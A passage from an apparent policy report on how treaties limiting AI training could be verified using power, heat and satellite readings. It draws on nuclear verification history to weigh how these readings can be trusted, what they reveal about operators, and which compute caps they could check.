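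Russia replaced the diffusion equipment at Verkh Neyvinsk with centrifuges between the 1960s and the 1990s. By 2000 the site had a capacity of 9.8 million SWU a year, about three times what diffusion would have provided with 910 MW. At the usual rates for centrifuges, the site's capacity would take only 110 to 340 MW. An analyst who saw the lower power figure and still assumed diffusion would have concluded that the plant had shrunk, and would have underestimated its capacity by a factor of 8 to 24.

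Small plants became even harder to detect. Pakistan's centrifuge plant at Kahuta had an estimated capacity of 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, enough for about 40 to 70 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms as enough for a weapon. By the same rates, Kahuta needed only 0.1 to 0.5 MW, while a diffusion plant of equal capacity would have needed roughly 2.5 to 4 MW. Zhang and von Hippel concluded that the commercial thermal satellites of 2000 could not monitor Kahuta. Two decades later, 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) described North Korea's plutonium reactors as easy to monitor from space, but its enrichment as much harder to discern.

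AI has no equivalent of a half-megawatt plant that can produce enough material for one or two bombs a year. A half-megawatt AI site would hold about 500 H100-equivalents and take more than a year and a half to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP. AI data centres can also produce more heat per square metre than enrichment plants. The Portsmouth diffusion plant typically used about 2.6 kW per square metre of its main buildings, and Kahuta's centrifuges used perhaps 0.15 to 0.46 kW. Ten megawatts of AI chips in 2,000 square metres would use 5 kW per square metre, so a large data centre resembles a diffusion plant more than a centrifuge plant.

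That comparison holds only for today's chips. If chip efficiency kept improving by 40 per cent a year, the rate given earlier, it would rise tenfold in about seven years. That is as much as enrichment gained from the change to centrifuges, but the improvement in chips would not come with a new kind of plant that inspectors could learn to recognise.

### How many kilotons was that?

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty raised a similar problem of conversion. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismometers around the world could easily detect an explosion of that size, but they recorded ground movement and the treaty limited energy. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general form of the conversion:

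$$M = A + B\log_{10} q + b$$

Here $M$ is the seismic magnitude, $q$ is the yield in kilotons, $A$ and $B$ are constants from tests of known yield, and $b$ is a correction for the rock under the test site. The United States had derived its constants mainly from its tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cooler and absorbs less, so the same explosion there produces a higher magnitude. An observer who leaves out $b$ will get an estimate that is $10^{b/B}$ times the true yield.

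American scientists had seen how large this error could be. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits seismic waves well. The Nevada formula estimated it at 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield.

When the two countries began to observe the limit in 1976, the US Air Force reported several Soviet tests well above it. A scientific panel agreed the next year that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. If the error in Kazakhstan had been as large as in Alaska, a 150-kiloton test would still have looked like 290 kilotons after half the correction ($150 \times \sqrt{3.75}$). For most of the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

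According to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, those who accused the Soviets of cheating put the largest Soviet tests at 260 to 800 kilotons. But the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes found that the seven largest tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attributed the accusations to a failure to allow properly for differences between the test sites.

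The argument was also about random error. In the 1980s, US officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, and told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might actually have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more. A state that planned to cheat could not count on the error being in its favour. A data centre operator has more control, because it can choose a number format that uses less energy per operation, and so know which way the estimate will be wrong.

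Combining methods reduces random error. If each of $Z$ methods is accurate to within a factor of $K$, and their errors are independent, the combined estimate is accurate to within

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

With $K = 2$, two methods give a factor of 1.6 and three give 1.5. Power and heat readings from the same data centre would bring much less improvement, because both measure the same energy.

### Measuring at the test site

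An explosion of known yield provides the missing correction, since $b$ is then the only unknown in the formula. Under the original treaty, each side was to share the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct area on ratification. The United States put off ratification, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988.

The Reagan administration wanted a different measurement, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other use on-site methods at one of its tests. At the American test in Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, slightly above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant seismometers gave 140 and that this was the planned yield. Both sides could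 have been reporting honestly, because even CORRTEX had an error of about 30 per cent.

Those visits gave each side direct experience of the other's site. The two countries then agreed on detailed rules for checking large tests, and in September 1990 the US Senate approved the treaty. By then the administration had stopped repeating the charge of "likely" violations. Calibration also seems to have made seismic estimates much more accurate. Estimates based on measurements from a station in Norway were within 30 per cent of the published yields for four Soviet tests, although that is a small sample.

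Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, argue that American officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. They cite the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) for the view that calibrated seismology could be about as accurate as CORRTEX. Van der Vink directed that study, so it is not independent support. But the basic point about geology does not depend on anyone's motives, and the Alaskan explosion had demonstrated it before the treaty existed.

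An inspector could calibrate a data centre in a similar way, by having the operator run a known job while a trusted meter records the energy used. Kimpson and colleagues' results suggest that this would help a great deal if the inspector can also rerun the declared work. Like CORRTEX, this calibration requires access and advance notice, so it would not help find hidden sites.

Inspectors would also have to check the hardware regularly and repeat the calibration after every major replacement. The rock under Kazakhstan stays the same from one test to the next, but an operator can replace its chips. A two-year-old calibration would underestimate the computing of a site with new chips by a factor of about two, which could make a violation look permitted. The Nevada formula caused the opposite error, making permitted tests look like violations.

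## How could rivals trust the readings without exposing secrets?

At a declared data centre, the power meter sits in a building that the operator owns, wires and guards. The inspecting state worries that the operator has falsified the reading, and the operator worries that the inspector's equipment will collect more data than the two sides agreed. Calibration solves neither problem, because it relies on a meter that both sides already trust.

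### From the supply cable to the inspector

A power meter measures the voltage of a supply and the current flowing through it, usually with a ring-shaped sensor around each cable. A small processor multiplies the two, averages the result and stores it with the time. An operator who wanted a lower reading could run a second cable outside the ring, reprogram the processor or edit the stored number, so each step needs its own protection.

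Neither side would accept a meter that the other had built alone. Taking it apart might not reveal sabotage. In a working paper, Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also writes that three decades of nuclear research have produced electronics that both rivals can trust, but only for extremely simple tasks.

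Cankaya proposes that each side rely on devices it made itself and that the two sides compare outputs. The working paper applies this to network traffic, but power should be easier to check this way because several sensors fit around the same cable. The operator and the inspector could each install one. If both are accurate to 1 per cent and their readings differ by 5 per cent, at least one sensor is faulty or has been tampered with. To reassure the operator that the inspector's meters contain no hidden microphones or transmitters, the inspector could deliver ten identical ones and let the operator choose which to install and which to dismantle.

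A meter measures only the current in the cables it surrounds, so inspectors would have to trace every supply into the building, including those from generators and batteries, preferably while the walls are still open. Meters on the rows of servers would also help. If the main meter shows 8 MW and the rows add up to 9.5 MW, some current is reaching the servers without passing through the main meter. Inspectors could also compare the readings with the electricity company's records, but *How to Catch a GPU* points out that this requires the company's cooperation. If the state owns the company, those records are little more trustworthy than the state's own declaration.

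A seal on the meter shows whether someone has opened it. Cankaya treats seals as only one layer of protection, because a state could secretly practise defeating them on a copy of the equipment. Guards, cameras or other sensors would therefore also monitor who enters the building and which devices they touch. Inspectors would check a random selection of parts as well, so a cheat would have to get past every layer each time.

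To make the operator's existing logs tamper-proof, Reinhold and Reuter propose linking the entries cryptographically, so that each new entry depends on the ones before it. A simple version stores a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, with every reading:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i, s_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $r_i$ is the new reading, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash and $s_i$ is a long random number known only to the operator. If the operator later changes a reading from 9.6 to 8 MW, its hash and every hash after it will no longer match the originals.

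The chain would be useless if the operator held the only copy, because the operator could alter a reading and quickly recalculate the whole chain. The inspector therefore has to receive the latest hash regularly, perhaps once an hour. The random number prevents the inspector from working out the readings from their hashes. A meter that reads from 0 to 20 MW in steps of 0.01 MW has only 2,001 possible readings, so without the random number an inspector could hash every one and see which matches.

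A chain of hashes can show that nobody has changed a reading since the meter stored it, but not that the reading was right. Reinhold and Reuter suggest including a hash of the logging software. This could reveal a later change to the program, but not a cable that the sensor doesn't monitor. They also warn that such a chain requires much more processing and storage. The burden is small for power readings, since a 100-byte entry every second comes to about 3 gigabytes a year, but network traffic produces far more records.

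The inspector's device might also leak secrets while sending the hashes, for instance through tiny variations in timing. In Cankaya's design, the operator gets a copy of everything the device sends and recalculates it to check that it contains only hashes. The operator then forwards the hashes through its own transmitter, which removes these variations. The inspector's device gets a copy of the forwarded signal to confirm that the operator hasn't altered the content.

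### Does the electricity match the heat?

An operator who falsifies the electricity reading also has to account for the heat. Suppose the operator declares a load of 8 MW, and the electricity meter agrees to within 1 per cent. The inspector also measures the flow and temperature rise of the water that cools the same equipment, and uses the coolant formula given earlier to calculate 10 MW of heat. The flow reading could be wrong by 2 per cent. If the water warms by 10 degrees, thermometers accurate to half a degree could add the 10 per cent error mentioned earlier, but thermometers accurate to 0.1 degrees would add only 2 per cent.

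| Measurement | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in | 7.9 MW | 8.1 MW |
| Heat out, thermometers accurate to 0.1 degrees | 9.6 MW | 10.4 MW |
| Heat out, thermometers accurate to 0.5 degrees | 8.8 MW | 11.2 MW |

With the better thermometers, the gap is between 1.5 and 2.5 MW. With the poorer ones, about 0.7 MW of heat still has no metered source even if every error is in the operator's favour, so measurement error alone can't explain the gap.

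The gap could still have an innocent explanation if the two measurements cover different equipment. A chiller that uses 1 MW of electricity to remove 4 MW of heat also gives off that 1 MW as heat. If the 8 MW covers only the servers and the thermometers are on the chiller's outer pipes, an honest site would show 10 MW of heat. The pipes might also carry heat from an office next door.

Stored heat could explain a short gap. If 500 tonnes of water in the cooling system cooled by 5 degrees, it would release an extra 2 MW for about an hour and a half. A gap that lasts for weeks needs a continuing source, most likely an unmetered electricity supply if both measurements cover the same equipment.

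Two megawatts would run about 1,600 H100s with their servers. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they could perform about $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 90 days. The gap suggests an undeclared load, but no power reading can prove that anyone has trained a forbidden model.

Both readings should also fit the list of declared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this comparison power accounting. The inspector calculates how much power the declared chips should draw and compares the result with the meter reading. In this example, 6,300 declared H100s would account for 8 MW at full load. But if they were less busy and drew only 6.4 MW, 1,260 undeclared H100s could run without raising the total above 8 MW. The inspector would therefore have to know how busy the declared chips were and how many there were. The paper suggests giving each chip a unique identifier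 so that inspectors can count them.

Matching readings don't prove honesty either. If an operator gave a hidden room its own power cable and cooling, both meters would still read 8 MW. The comparison is better at catching someone who tampered with one measurement but forgot the other or couldn't reach it.

### What would the readings give away?

Records detailed enough to reveal cheating could also reveal an honest operator's secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warns that even summary records might show how often an AI laboratory runs experiments. Records of when chips are available or out of service might show how reliable a country's computing is. An inspector could learn which sites do national-security work and how fast the state could mobilise its computing in a crisis. A rival could also combine the records with satellite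 images and hiring data, or store them until better AI could extract more. Daley bases these warnings on general reasoning and doesn't measure the risks.

Traffic records may be more revealing. Reinhold and Reuter compare the metadata of a connection to the labels and date stamp on an envelope. If a defence ministry sent large files to the same data centre every night, anyone reading the traffic log could tell that the data centre had a military customer, even if every file were encrypted.

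| Record the inspector sees | What it can help check | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly electricity total | Whether average load fits the declaration | Growth of the site |
| Hourly power and heat | Undeclared loads that last for hours | Outages, and when large jobs start and stop |
| Power every half second | The rhythm of a training run | Length of training steps, failures, changes of method |
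| Metadata of outside connections | Links to other data centres | Customers and their working hours |

Averaging the readings over time is the simplest way to protect the operator's secrets. A daily average would still reveal a 2 MW gap that lasted all day, but one that lasted two hours would shrink to 0.17 MW, about 2 per cent of the declared load and too small to distinguish from the meter errors. Averaging also removes the rhythm in power use that might identify training. For network traffic, Reinhold and Reuter suggest recording only the part of an address that identifies a network, not the part that identifies a single computer.

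Inspectors could also open only a random sample of the detailed records, as with network taps. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, Cankaya gives the chance that $n$ random checks will find at least one as

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an operator falsified the power log throughout a 90-day training run, about a quarter of the year's 8,760 hourly records would be false. An inspector who opened 10 records at random would have a 94 per cent chance of finding a false one. If only 1 per cent of the records were false, the inspector would have to open about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. The operator can't change the records after the inspector chooses which to open, because the inspector already holds their hashes. Both figures assume that a check always recognises a false record. Each check needs something to compare the record with, such as the heat record for the same hour.

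Limits on access can protect secrets during a visit. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed only containers big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. A similar rule for data centres might let inspectors follow any large cable or pipe and count the chips, but not look at screens or copy files.

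Some checks need the secret data itself. Nuclear inspectors had this problem with warheads, whose radiation can reveal their design. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system that uses a closed computer to analyse the radiation and tells inspectors only whether the object passed. For AI, the working paper proposes at least three closed computers inside the data centre, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All three would receive the same records and release a result only if they agreed. Such a system could perhaps compare half-second power readings with a declared job without showing the readings to the inspector. The design is still a draft, and Cankaya lists several parts that nobody has built or tested.

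Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspector can ask enough questions. If a site's load is between 0 and 16 MW, an inspector could ask whether it is above 8 MW, then above 4 or 12 MW depending on the answer, and so on. Six answers would narrow the load to a range of 0.25 MW. The parties would have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often an inspector could ask them. Cankaya would also limit the number of faults, because a dishonest device could pass on one bit of information each time it deliberately failed.

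### Three inspections or seven

All of these remedies withhold something an inspector might want, and Daley thinks this could keep rivals from reaching an agreement. His example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections would have helped, but they would also have given foreign inspectors a chance to spy. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

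Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical calculation. No such calculation could have settled the matter. For example, if 50 suspicious tremors occurred in a year and 5 were secret tests, inspecting 3 tremors at random would have a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and inspecting 7 would have a 55 per cent chance. A government would still have to judge which chance was enough. Other disagreements also remained in 1963, including over inspection procedures, so the failure can't be blamed only on the gap of four inspections a year.

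Daley describes a feedback loop in AI agreements. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of espionage. Better AI makes it easier to detect cheating but also to extract secrets from the same records, so a technical improvement could make an agreement less likely.

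The argument is more convincing for detailed records than for coarse ones. For a commercial site, a monthly electricity total reveals little that satellite images and public filings don't already suggest. Half-second readings are much more sensitive, and an inspector would need them to recognise training at the building's meter. The loop therefore matters most if an agreement has to distinguish one kind of computing from another.

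Rivals have accepted extensive access for inspectors at missile factories, but AI data centres are harder to inspect because the same machines can run both permitted and forbidden work. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large AI clusters between the two.

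Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design the monitoring system so that it separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He considers this unproven against a hostile state. He expects such measures only to slow the loop, because the filter is also a form of monitoring and will leak some information.

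### Judging adequacy without the worst case

Another way to slow the loop is to demand less certainty. The first lesson that *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) draws from nuclear arms control is that good verification avoids worst-case thinking and planning. Panda and McKeon recognise that governments find this hard, because the more dangerous a technology is, the less they can ignore the worst outcome. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike.

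The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections aim to detect promptly when someone diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material. As under Nitze's standard, inspectors may miss small violations as long as they catch significant ones in time. An AI agreement could put numbers on this by requiring monitors to detect an undeclared load of, say, 2 MW within a month.

Daley also argues that a conceivable evasion does not necessarily make an agreement unverifiable. His example is a nuclear test in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic signal. The method was real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and other signs that might give the test away. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. Daley wants the parties to test claims about evasion against agreed scenarios, with independent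 replication and published ranges of uncertainty. He and Panda agree that what counts as adequate verification depends on politics as well as technology.

Cankaya offers a more exact reason to accept imperfect detection. A state that wants to cheat secretly should be deterred if

$$p \times L > G$$

where $p$ is the chance of discovery, $L$ is what discovery would cost the state and $G$ is what it expects to gain. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the cost has to be more than 3.3 times the gain. Cankaya still designs the equipment to withstand the most capable state attackers. This is compatible with Panda and McKeon's advice, because engineers can prepare for a strong opponent without a government treating every remaining gap as a reason to reject the agreement.

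The case for tolerating some doubt is weaker if a small lead in AI could become permanent, because the gain from cheating might then be so large that no realistic penalty would deter it. Daley accepts that a state expecting such a lead would have little reason to join an agreement, and he assumes that both sides would rather avoid surprises than win an uncertain race. Panda and McKeon's advice also works best under that assumption.

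### What happens when the readings disagree?

Cankaya points out that deliberate evasion, a fault in the checking software and a cosmic ray that changes one bit in a computer's memory can all produce mismatches that look the same. The risk of discovery will stop deterring operators if they can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation, false alarms will destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

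The parties would need to test the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal. Cankaya also wants them to agree on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends in a clear finding of either technical error or bad faith, but does not specify the details.

Inspectors could begin investigating the 2 MW gap by replacing the thermometers and comparing both sides' electricity meters. If the gap remained, they would ask the operator for a plan of the pipes and an explanation. A chiller or a neighbouring building might account for the heat. They could also ask the operator to reveal the detailed logs for some of the hours when the gap appeared. In Cankaya's scheme, an operator who can't produce a record that matches the inspector's hash fails the check, whatever caused the gap.

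If the explanation didn't hold up, the next step would be a visit. Daley proposes that a jointly run technical body request managed access, meaning an inspection with agreed limits to protect unrelated secrets. The inspectors could follow the pipes to the source of the heat. If they found a room of undeclared servers, they would still have to check whether it contained AI chips and what those chips had been used for to determine which rule the operator had broken.

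Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond. Responses could range from more intensive inspections to suspending access to each other's markets. The procedure also has to be fast, because evidence that arrives after someone has trained and copied a forbidden model comes too late to prevent it. The 1,600 hidden H100s would need about six months to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, so a month-long investigation could still finish in time. A hidden site with 100 MW of recent chips could get there in three days, possibly before inspectors had finished checking their instruments.

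## Which limits on AI could these readings check?

How useful a reading is depends on what the parties have agreed to. A hidden load of 2 MW would run about 1,600 H100s, a hundred times as many as the strictest proposal below would leave unmonitored. A load that size could be a serious violation under that proposal, but it would hardly matter under a cap of 130 MW.

### Published limits in megawatts

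Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has proposed a limit of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, and his co-authors have proposed $10^{19}$ FLOP/s. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence described earlier, would start monitoring at 16 H100-equivalents.

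Governments have used similar thresholds to trigger reporting and other duties, not to forbid anything. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to report computing clusters of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s and training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, which places extra duties on its developer.

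| Limit | Origin | H100s | Power with H100s | Power with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ FLOP/s | Aguirre's proposal; revoked US reporting rule | 100,000 | 130 MW | 73 MW |
| $10^{19}$ FLOP/s | Proposal by Miotti and co-authors | 10,000 | 13 MW | 7 MW |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal by Scher and colleagues | 16 | About 20 kW | 12 kW |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP in total | Revoked US reporting rule | 32,000 for 90 days | 42 MW | 24 MW |
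| $10^{25}$ FLOP in total | EU AI Act | 3,200 for 90 days | 4.2 MW | 2.4 MW |

The table assumes that an H100 has a 16-bit peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and draws 1.3 kW, including its share of the server's power, and that a B200 has a peak of $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s and draws 1.84 kW. The table excludes cooling, so a whole site with a PUE of 1.25 would draw a quarter more. The last two rows also assume that training lasts 90 days and achieves 40 per cent of peak speed.

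These conversions use only the headline numbers, and the definitions behind them can matter as much. For example, if a cap of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s counted 8-bit operations, half as many chips, drawing half the power, would reach it. A cap could also apply to a single running model instead of a building. One building might then hold ten models, each below the cap, and a meter on the main supply could not show how the operator had divided the chips among them.

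### A cap on the size of a facility

Installed power and cooling capacity are the most useful readings for a cap on size, because a site can't run more chips at once than it can supply and cool. They are better for showing that a site is under the cap than that it is over. If a site's computers can draw only 50 MW, it must be below the cap of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s unless it has chips more efficient than the B200. A site with 130 MW might be full of H100s and exactly at the cap, full of B200s and 77 per cent above it, or full of ordinary servers and far below it.

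Satellite images leave a wider range of doubtful cases. If the true IT power could be 1.4 times higher or lower than the estimate, which is Epoch AI's usual error, analysts could clear sites that appear to have less than about 52 MW. They could be fairly confident that a site appearing to have more than 182 MW was over the cap, but only if they knew it was full of H100s or newer chips. Inspectors would have to count the chips at sites in between. If efficiency keeps improving by 40 per cent a year, the 52 MW threshold will fall to about 27 MW in two years.

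Chinese sites are harder to assess because China is trying to build its own range of AI chips instead of buying American ones. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks those chips are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a Chinese chip did half as much calculation per watt as an H100, a 130 MW site using it would have half the computing allowed by the cap, but an American analyst who used Nvidia's figures would think the site was at the limit. This is the same mistake as applying the Nevada formula to tests in Kazakhstan, and it could lead to the same kind of false accusation.

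An operator could also keep every building under the cap and connect several of them by fibre, so the agreement would have to specify the connection speed at which two buildings count as one. Inspectors would need to compare the number and type of chips on site with the manufacturers' delivery records to account for chips that are switched off.

The parties could avoid most of these problems by writing the cap in megawatts. A meter that both sides trust would then be enough to check a declared site, and nobody would have to count chips or agree on their speed. But the parties would have to lower the cap regularly as chips improved.

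### Notice of large training runs

A limit on total FLOP also needs a record over time, because the total depends on how long the chips work as well as how fast:

$$C = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} N(t)\,R\,u(t)\,dt$$

A run's total computation is calculated with the same product as before, but the number of working chips $N$ and the share of peak speed $u$ can now change during the run. At 40 per cent of peak, 10,000 H100s reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in 29 days, and 1,000 take about 290 days. A single reading, however accurate, can't show how much of that computation either group of chips has done.

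The record has to be continuous. If the meter at the larger site failed for a week, the chips could do $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP unrecorded, almost a quarter of the threshold. The record also has to track the model from site to site, since a developer could do a fifth of the training at each of five sites and carry the saved model between them on a disk.

A complete energy record can rule out a large run. Using 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent of peak speed, B200s would need about 2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to perform $10^{25}$ FLOP, excluding cooling. A site whose computers used less than that since the last inspection almost certainly did not complete such a run, unless it had more efficient chips. Over 90 days, 2 GWh is an average of just under 1 MW, so the test could rule out such a run at many small sites but hardly any large ones.

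Showing that a run took place is much harder. H100s doing 16-bit work at 40 per cent of peak would need about 9 GWh for the same calculation. A site with 13 MW of computers running at 80 per cent load for 90 days uses 22 GWh, enough for two to eleven such runs. The site could also have used all that energy for inference or for training a hundred small models that nobody had to report.

The AI Act's notice rule does not rely on such checks. The developer adds up its own computing and has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that lies risks a fine under European law, but a rival state would face no court that could fine it, so a treaty would need evidence from somebody other than the developer.

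War on the Rocks suggests two sources of that evidence. An agreement could require data centres to log how their operators use them. As a further step, chips could use cryptography to attest to their own use without revealing the details of training. Unlike power records, the logs would link computing to a particular model. Inspectors could check the logs using the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose.

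If the parties want notice before a run starts, the readings also have to arrive quickly. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can pass $10^{25}$ FLOP in three days, so a monthly electricity total would arrive weeks too late. The same site would need about a month to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, so weekly readings might be enough for that threshold.

### A pause in training while inference continues

A site may keep drawing as much electricity during this kind of pause as it did before. An operator that stopped training on 100 MW of chips could use them to serve customers the next day, and neither the cooling towers nor an hourly power meter would necessarily show a difference.

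A complete pause is in one respect easier to check than a limit on large runs, because a confirmed training rhythm in the power readings would prove a violation whatever the size of the model. But some inference jobs may have a similar rhythm, and smoothing the power draw for the grid can hide the training rhythm.

A small share of a large site could do a lot of forbidden computing. Five per cent of a 100 MW site is 5 MW, enough to run and cool about 3,100 H100s. They could perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in three months, and the weather or customer demand could easily change the site's load by 5 per cent. A cap on bandwidth between groups of chips would be more useful than a power meter, because it would restrict conventional training even on a small part of the site. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that such a cap may not stop reinforcement learning.

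Comparing power with external traffic could help fill that gap. Based on DeepSeek's figures, 10 MW of H100s would produce about 9.5 million tokens per second. If a tap at the boundary recorded only 6 million leaving the site, more than a third of the expected output would be missing. Reinforcement learning would produce such a shortfall, because the model's attempts stay inside the building and become training material. A larger model, longer prompts or idle chips would also produce one. To learn how many tokens to expect, inspectors would therefore need the operator to declare its models and would have to rerun some of the work. A determined operator might also send streams of useless text to fake customers. The comparison would still make this harder, because producing the text takes computing, unless the operator replayed old answers.

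The parties could make a pause simpler to verify by dividing their data centres into two groups. The first group would shut down completely, and a power reading near zero, with no heat from the cooling equipment, would be good evidence that it had. The second would run only inference, under a bandwidth cap and with inspectors on site. This would leave some expensive chips idle, and governments may not accept it for a long pause. Staff would still be an important source of information, since people who had recently trained models would know if their employer had started again.

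### A ban on small unmonitored clusters

Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers and draw as much electricity as about 18 American homes. Inspectors could not identify them from satellite images or utility records, because even a site with 100 chips can pass for a shop. A power meter becomes useful only once inspectors are inside a building, where it might lead them to a locked room with an unexpected electricity supply.

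A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about 50 years to perform $10^{25}$ FLOP, and six months to perform $10^{23}$. A low threshold is still useful because Scher and colleagues want to restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training, and experiments often need much less computing than a finished model. It also stops a state from claiming that a thousand clusters of this size are harmless hobby projects. Public allegations of smuggled or missing chips cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 18,000 such clusters.

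The parties would have to rely mainly on records of where each chip went, from the factory through every resale. For chips sold before the agreement, they might need an amnesty or a buyback scheme, together with rewards for people who report hidden chips. On-chip reporting, such as regular confirmation of a chip's location, could help with new chips if the hardware became reliable enough.

Proving a violation, on the other hand, would be easy. If every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be monitored, an inspector who finds 20 such chips in an unregistered basement doesn't have to establish what anyone used them for, because possessing them without monitoring is itself the offence. The dual-use problem that complicates the other three commitments therefore doesn't arise.

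### Where power and imagery rank among the methods

Each of the other methods answers a question that power, heat and satellite images leave open.

| Method | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Number and type of chips that exist, and where they should be | Chips already sold or smuggled |
| Inspections | Contents of the racks, and cables that bypass the meter | Need access, and a known address |
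| On-chip reporting | How much work each chip did | Tamper-resistant hardware not yet available |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether a declared job took place as described | Doesn't cover work that nobody declared |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Purpose of the work, and sites unknown to inspectors | Small, loyal or frightened teams |

The four groups of researchers cited in this report differ on how much weight to give power data and satellite images, largely because they assume different amounts of cooperation. Wasil and colleagues give these the most prominence. They begin with methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, including energy monitoring and satellite imagery, and then turn to inspections and special hardware for cases where a state agrees to more.

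Baker and colleagues consider declared sites and a capable opponent, so they rank power meters and images below secure chips, monitoring devices beside the chips, and people. Harack and colleagues also rank cooperation above watching from a distance.

Scher and Thiergart put chip tracking first. Scher and colleagues also make it central to their later draft treaty, which is the only sensible choice with a threshold as low as 16 H100s.

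Images and grid data should come first for noticing a new, undeclared 100 MW site, because they need no permission and the site is hard to disguise. They should rank much lower for finding out what a declared site computed last month. Separating the two uses reconciles most of these views. Disagreement remains over sites of roughly 1 to 10 MW, where chip records may be incomplete and searches unreliable.

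### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The agreements announced by the United States and China contain no cap on data centres, no duty to report training runs and no pause. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade consultations in the United States. Later that month they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

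On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These exchanges would not require power readings, since a state can share its test methods without letting anyone measure its data centres.

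Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Electricity use couldn't show whether a human had made the decision to start such an operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

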